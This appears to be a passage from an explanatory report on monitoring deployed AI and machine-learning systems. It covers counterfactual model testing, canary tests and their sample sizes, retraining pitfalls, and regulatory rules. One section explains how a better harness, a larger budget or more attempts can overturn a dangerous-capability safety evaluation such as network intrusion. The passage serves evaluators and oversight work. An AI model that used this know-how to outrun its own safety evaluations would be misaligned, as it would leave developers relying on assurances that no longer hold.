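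Counterfactual model testing reproduces both changes on old data whose labels are already known. It starts with signals from the pipeline, such as whether a record matched, how old a stored summary is, or which software version ran. Similar signals, the counts of missing data, gave early warnings in the hospital systems, but here the team also uses the signals to recreate the fault. For example, if customers' ages are missing in 60% of current rows, the test deletes ages from old rows until the same share is missing, then fills the gaps exactly as the live software does.

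The team then reweights the old rows to match the current population, using only variables that the faults have not affected. If A stands for those variables, each old row gets the weight P₁(A)/P₀(A), the current frequency of its values of A divided by their old frequency. The team runs the model on the altered and reweighted rows and compares its predictions with the known labels to estimate current accuracy. Repeating the test without one of the faults gives an estimate of how much repairing that fault would help.

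In an invented example, the model is right for 90% of long-standing customers whose listening records match and 60% of those whose records fail to match. It is right for 70% of new customers either way. New customers have grown from 20% to 50% of the total, and half of all records fail to match.

| Changes reproduced on the old data | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.0% |
| New mix of customers | 80.0% |
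| Failed matches | 74.0% |
| Both | 72.5% |

Repairing the matches would raise accuracy by 7.5 points, from 72.5% to 80.0%. A test on the old mix of customers would have predicted a gain of 12 points, because that mix included more of the long-standing customers whom the fault affects. The remaining drop from 86.0% to 80.0% comes from the change in customers, which no repair to the pipeline will reverse.

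Leest and colleagues tested the method on real data with simulated faults, for cancellations, taxi journeys, loan defaults and twelve other prediction tasks. Reproducing both changes usually gave the best estimate of current performance. With missing data in the cancellation model, the average error in estimating F1 was 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. There were exceptions, such as loan defaults with missing data, where assuming no change in F1 gave a slightly smaller error. Allowing for the current population improved the average estimate of the gain from a repair in every combination of dataset, type of fault and performance measure.

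The researchers then tracked the cancellation model for 12 weeks and simulated five faults. Correct labels arrived only after 37 days. In week 6, a large share of customer profiles failed to match, but repairing this would have helped little. Repairing a smaller-looking fault in how the software recorded payment methods would have helped more. In week 9, the method correctly identified fixing a currency-unit error as the most valuable repair, although it underestimated the benefit. If it had not accounted for the change in customers, it would have predicted slight harm from the repair.

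The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. None of the simulated faults caused the drop, which came as the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. The researchers don't know the cause, but it may be concept shift, which the test could miss because it assumes that customers with the same values of A have the same characteristics and cancel at the same rate as before. If that changes, old labels give the wrong answer for current customers.

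In most tests, the researchers also gave the method a list of the faults present. When they left some of four simultaneous faults off the list, the method's average errors increased, but its estimates of a known repair's benefit were still more accurate than assuming no benefit. A team using the method would have to build the pipeline signals and write instructions for recreating each type of fault, and the researchers did not measure how much work this takes in a live product.

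### The methods compared

| Method | New labels needed | Changes it can detect | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | None | Changes in binned inputs or outputs | None with a fixed threshold | Alarms for harmless changes; misses concept shift with stable inputs |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | None | Changes in one input or output | Limits false alarms for a single test | Repeated use causes false alarms; a detected change may be harmless |
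| Label-shift correction | None | Changes in how common each class is | Estimates approach the true rates if its assumptions hold | Inputs within a class also change |
| D3M | None | Inputs on which equally good models disagree more | Limits false alarms and detects some shifts, in an idealised version | Concept shift; a deployed model that is already poor |
| Sequential risk monitoring | A representative sample over time | Any shift that raises average error enough | Limits the chance of ever having a false alarm | Slow when labels are few or the rise is small or recent |
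| PPRM | A few at every step, plus a judge's marks | Any shift that raises average error enough | Limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, whatever the judge's quality | A weak judge saves no time |
| Counterfactual model testing | None, but needs old labelled data and pipeline signals | Known pipeline faults and measurable population changes | None | Unrecorded faults; concept shift |

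## Repeated tests and rules for re-evaluation

An alarm is useful only if somebody knows which decision it affects and what to do next. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, draws on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. Workshop participants complained that it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do after finding an anomaly.

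### A record of assumptions

For each score it relies on, a team can record in advance the conditions the score depends on, a signal that would void it, and the person who will respond to that signal. The table lists these for the invented customer-support assistant, which scored 80% on its original test but 66% under production conditions.

| Condition | At release | Signal that voids the score | Who acts |
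|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 66% of 1,000 cases solved, give or take 3 points | Fewer than 60% solved in a monthly sample | Head of support returns billing questions to staff |
| Model | Provider's snapshot dated 2 November | A withdrawal notice or a canary alarm | Engineer on duty reruns the test |
| Harness | Build 4.2, with its prompt, tools and effort setting | Any change to these | Author of the change reruns the test before release |
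| Inputs | Random October conversations with existing UK customers | A new country, product or type of customer | Product manager collects new cases |
| Grader | Customer does not write again within a week | A change in how the company logs repeat messages | Data analyst regrades saved cases |
| Date | 10 November 2026 | 10 May 2027, if nothing happens sooner | Product manager orders a full retest |
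| Decision | Assistant answers billing questions alone while it solves at least 60% | Permission to do more, such as issuing refunds | Head of support sets a new limit |

The 60% limit is based on the company's decision about whether to keep using the assistant. The company might calculate, for example, that below 60% the assistant makes more work for staff than it saves. A fall to 63% wouldn't change the decision, so the company doesn't need to pay for a test that can detect it. If the company lets the assistant issue refunds, the old limit no longer applies, even if the assistant solves as many cases as before, because a wrong refund costs more than a wrong answer.

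The company can't inspect some of these conditions. For example, it can read its own prompt but not the provider's serving code. Rao and colleagues describe a similar gap for model developers, who may not know how customers use a model unless the customers tell them. The company needs a test that would reveal a change in the conditions it can't inspect.

### Canary tests

A canary test is a small fixed set of tasks that a team runs repeatedly against the live system. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, recommend similar small tests for coding agents. They point out that developers often don't know why a benchmark score has moved by a few points. Each of their tests checks one behaviour. For example, one test uses a question about the weather in Mountain View, and the agent fails if it answers without searching the web.

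For a simple task, such a test can require a particular action. A complex task may have several good solutions, so Mullen and Gunderman suggest checking the outcome instead, perhaps with a language model as judge. They advise developers to run the tests in batches and track the pass rate, rather than block a code change because of one failed run, since agents vary from run to run. They also want full benchmarks, because an agent can pass every small check and fail the whole job.

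These tests were designed for development, but a team can also run them on the finished product every day. They should include situations that have caused trouble before, such as resuming a session after a long break.

### How many runs a canary needs

Suppose that a system solves 70% of tasks and the team wants to detect a fall to 67%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs for each version is

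n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the chosen significance level and power. This gives

n = 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,760.

The formula assumes that each version attempts its own random tasks. Much of the variation then comes from one version drawing harder tasks than the other. The team can remove this by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. If q is the share of tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails, and δ is the fall in the success rate, the number of tasks is

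n = 7.85 × (q − δ²) / δ².

| Share of tasks with different results (q) | Tasks needed to detect a 3-point fall |
|---|---|
| 43%, as if the results were unrelated | 3,760 |
| 13% | 1,130 |
| 5% | 430 |

The middle row is a realistic guide for some agents, because *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that rerunning an unchanged agent reversed about 13% of results on hard programming tasks. The required number of tasks falls quickly if the team can tolerate a larger drop. With q still at 13%, detecting a 6-point drop takes about 280 tasks.

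Even with pairing, a small canary is poor at detecting small declines. Detecting a 3-point fall with 50 tasks run once a day would take about 23 days of runs before a change and 23 after it. Comparing one day with the next would reliably detect only a fall of about 14 points or more. Repeated runs also measure performance only on those 50 tasks, so a team that wants to know about other tasks needs to add them to the set.

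Canaries work much better for behaviours that almost never fail. Suppose an agent searches the web for live information 98% of the time, and a faulty prompt lowers this to 60%. If the team makes ten runs a day and treats two or more failures as a warning, it has a 95% chance of catching the fault on the first day, but it would also get about six false warnings a year. If it required a second batch of ten to have two or more failures as well, it would get about one false warning every ten years and still catch the fault 91% of the time.

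### How canaries stop working

A canary can be too narrow. If a fault affects only refund requests and the canary contains none, a thousand reruns will not reveal it. Drawing tasks from recent production traffic helps, but the team has to update them as customers change. It should run the old and new sets side by side for a while, with the system unchanged, or it will confuse a change in the tasks with a change in the product. (This is an anchor run on a small scale.)

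The tasks can also leak into a model's training data, as some benchmark tasks have, and the pass rate may then stay high while performance in production gets worse. Evaluators can check for this by writing new tasks on the same pattern. If a model does much better on the old tasks, it was probably trained on them.

Tuning against the canary is harder to avoid, because fixing failed tests is part of an engineer's job. Mullen and Gunderman suggest letting a language model rewrite an agent's prompt until a failing test passes, using the other tests to catch damage elsewhere. This repairs a known fault efficiently, but makes the tests weaker evidence about the product. Suppose engineers try 20 equally good prompts on 50 tasks and keep the best. If reruns of one prompt reverse 13% of results, the winning score will be about 7 points too high through luck alone. A second set of tasks, kept unused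 until just before a release, would expose this error.

### When to test again

A team can repeat an evaluation at fixed intervals (a calendar rule) or after a particular change, such as a new model, harness, prompt, tool or group of users (an event rule). If a fault starts at a random moment, a test every six months finds it after three months on average. An event rule can catch a fault before release, but only if somebody knows about the change. Unlike a prompt edit, a gradual change in a hospital's patients may leave no record. A team therefore needs event rules for the changes it makes and a calendar rule for those it can't see, with detectors and canaries running between tests.

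Which test to run depends on what changed. A new model needs the full evaluation in the production harness, including the parts of the harness that compensated for the old model's weaknesses. If a prompt or tool changes, paired runs on the existing tasks are often enough. A new user group makes the existing tasks unrepresentative, so the team needs labelled cases from that group. If only the grader has changed, the team can regrade saved answers without rerunning the model.

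For clinical models, Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose a review if the AUROC falls by more than 5% or the calibration slope moves by more than 20%. A population stability index above 0.1 would call for an investigation, and one above 0.2 for retraining. They also recommend retraining every 6 to 12 months, on at least 5,000 patient encounters. They tell hospitals to adjust these numbers to their own patients and tolerance for risk.

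Kopanitsa's published results for four hospital systems give a rough test of the AUROC and calibration limits. None of the four would have triggered a review based on its average results for the first six months, although calibration had already worsened by 12% to 14% in the deterioration and sepsis systems. Both later exceeded the calibration limit, with declines of about 30%. The scan-reading system exceeded only the AUROC limit, with a fall of 8%, and the outpatient system exceeded neither. Monitoring both measures was worthwhile, but a hospital that wanted an early warning would need tighter limits.

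### Releasing a change in stages

In shadow running, a new version receives copies of live requests, but nobody sees or acts on its answers. The hospitals near Boston tested their sepsis model this way. A shadow test uses current inputs and can expose crashes, slow replies and wrong answers without harming anyone. Like Deployment Simulation, it can't measure how users react, and testing an agent this way requires simulated tools.

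A gradual rollout then gives the new version to a small random group of users. Suppose the support assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day and the company moves 1% of customers to a new version. To detect a fall from 66% to 63% against the much larger remaining group, the company needs about 2,000 conversations, which takes two days. But its grader checks a week later whether the customer has written again, so the result takes nine days. Moving to 10% of customers on day three would expose more of them to the new version before the result is known. If the new version made an extra 20% of cases fail, two days at 1% would cause 400 extra failures, compared with 40,000 in two days of a full release.

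Rolling back to the earlier version limits the damage from a bad release if the old version still exists and can read any data the new one has saved. A company that rents its model depends on the provider to keep the old snapshot. Rollback restores only the model and the harness, so if a change in customers triggered the alarm, the old version may do no better.

### When retraining is the wrong response

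Retraining is appropriate when the population, or the relation between inputs and outcomes, has changed lastingly and the team has enough recent cases with correct labels. An alarm can have other causes, and for some of them retraining makes things worse.

| Cause of the alarm | Better response | What retraining could do |
|---|---|---|
| Software replaces missing records with zeros | Repair the software | Teach the model to expect zeros, so that the later repair causes a new fault |
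| Doctors prevent the events that the model predicts | Estimate the outcomes without the model | Teach the model that those patients are safe |
| Predicted risks are too high, but their order is right | Recalibrate the risks | Fix the risks but disturb the order |
| A new judge marks more strictly | Compare both judges on saved answers | Fit the model to the new judge's preferences |
| Customers change, but errors stay equally common | Keep watching | Add cost and risk for no gain |

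Retraining a model on new data can also make it worse at what it learned earlier. Al-Horani and Tadesse warn of this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, and give the example of an imaging model that forgets rare tumour patterns. The loss may not show in overall accuracy. Suppose rare tumours appear in 0.5% of scans, and retraining lowers the model's accuracy on them from 90% to 50% but raises it by one percentage point on all other scans. Overall accuracy still rises by about 0.8 points. A team therefore needs to test a retrained model separately on old and rare cases before replacing the existing one.

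In Al-Horani and Tadesse's procedure, a person reviews the cause before anyone decides whether to keep monitoring, recalibrate or roll back. This review matters more than the exact limits, because a stability index above 0.2 could have any of the input-related causes in the table, and an automatic rule would retrain the model in every case.

### Safety evaluations that expire

A company that tests a support assistant wants to know how well it works in one harness. A developer that tests whether a model can break into computer networks may need a much stronger conclusion, namely that nobody with access to the model can make it succeed. If b is the budget for each task and c is the highest acceptable success rate, the claim is

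max V(M, H, b) < c,

where the maximum covers every harness and budget that a user could realistically bring, with the tasks and grading fixed. A test with one harness and one budget measures a single value of V, so apart from sampling error it gives only a lower limit on the maximum. A better harness can overturn a reassuring result years after release, even though the model has not changed. A worse harness can't restore it.

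Such gains can be large on ordinary programming tasks. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 22 points higher with its strongest harness than with its weakest. Gains on dangerous tasks could be smaller or larger, but a developer has little reason to assume they would be zero.

A larger budget matters even if the harness stays the same, because it pays for more attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack 1% of the time. A developer who makes 50 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who can afford 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that a failed one doesn't alert the victim. If the price of running a model falls by five-sixths, the attacker gets six times as many attempts for the same money, so the developer's 50 attempts are no longer a fair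 test.

The assumption record for a safety evaluation should name the harness, the number of attempts and the money spent per task. Events that void the record include a public harness that clearly improves the same model on related tasks, a large fall in price, and access to a powerful new tool. The developer also has to keep the old model and test environment working so that it can rerun the evaluation.

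It can also leave a margin below the limit. If the limit is 50%, a measured rate of 20% would stay under it after a gain of 22 points, the difference between those two harnesses, but a rate of 35% would not. The margin matters most for a model with openly published weights, because the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A developer that hosts its own model can still restrict access or add safeguards after a worrying retest.

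### What the FDA, the EU and NIST require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, generally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for planned changes in advance. The agency sets out its non-binding advice in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). An earlier version of the FDA guidance, from December 2024, defines the contents of a plan:

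- The description of modifications lists the planned changes.
- The modification protocol gives the methods for developing and testing each change, with pass marks set beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

For example, the maker of software that detects tumours in scans might plan to retrain it each year and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the original on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. As the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains, a manufacturer that makes a listed change exactly as the protocol specifies only has to document it in its quality system. Any other change, such as adding a new type of scan, falls under the FDA's ordinary rules for modified devices.

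The law behind these plans, *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, also keeps standards from slipping gradually. A manufacturer can win clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA originally authorised. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than the last changed one.

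A change control plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes to the device. It is poorly suited to changes in patients or hospital routines, which nobody plans. Al-Horani and Tadesse make a similar criticism. Under the statute, the FDA may, but need not, require a plan to include notification if the device stops working as intended.

*Article 72* of the EU's AI Act (current text from the AI Act Service Desk) requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. They must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and they must have a written monitoring plan. The article sets no interval between tests and no limit on how far performance may fall, so the provider has to choose both.

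The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) loosened these rules in July 2026. The European Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, instead of issuing a binding template. The regulation also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, but not Article 72 itself. The duty to monitor therefore has little practical effect until those rules and requirements apply, which is from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

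Systems already on the market before those dates are also exempt until their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic's risk model could therefore stay outside the Act for years while its patients changed and its predictions got worse, although medical-device law might still require monitoring.

NIST's report on monitoring imposes no requirements. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: a system's functions, infrastructure, human users, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. They found a lack of trusted standards for any of the six, and they list how often to monitor as an open question. According to one paper they cite, standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year.
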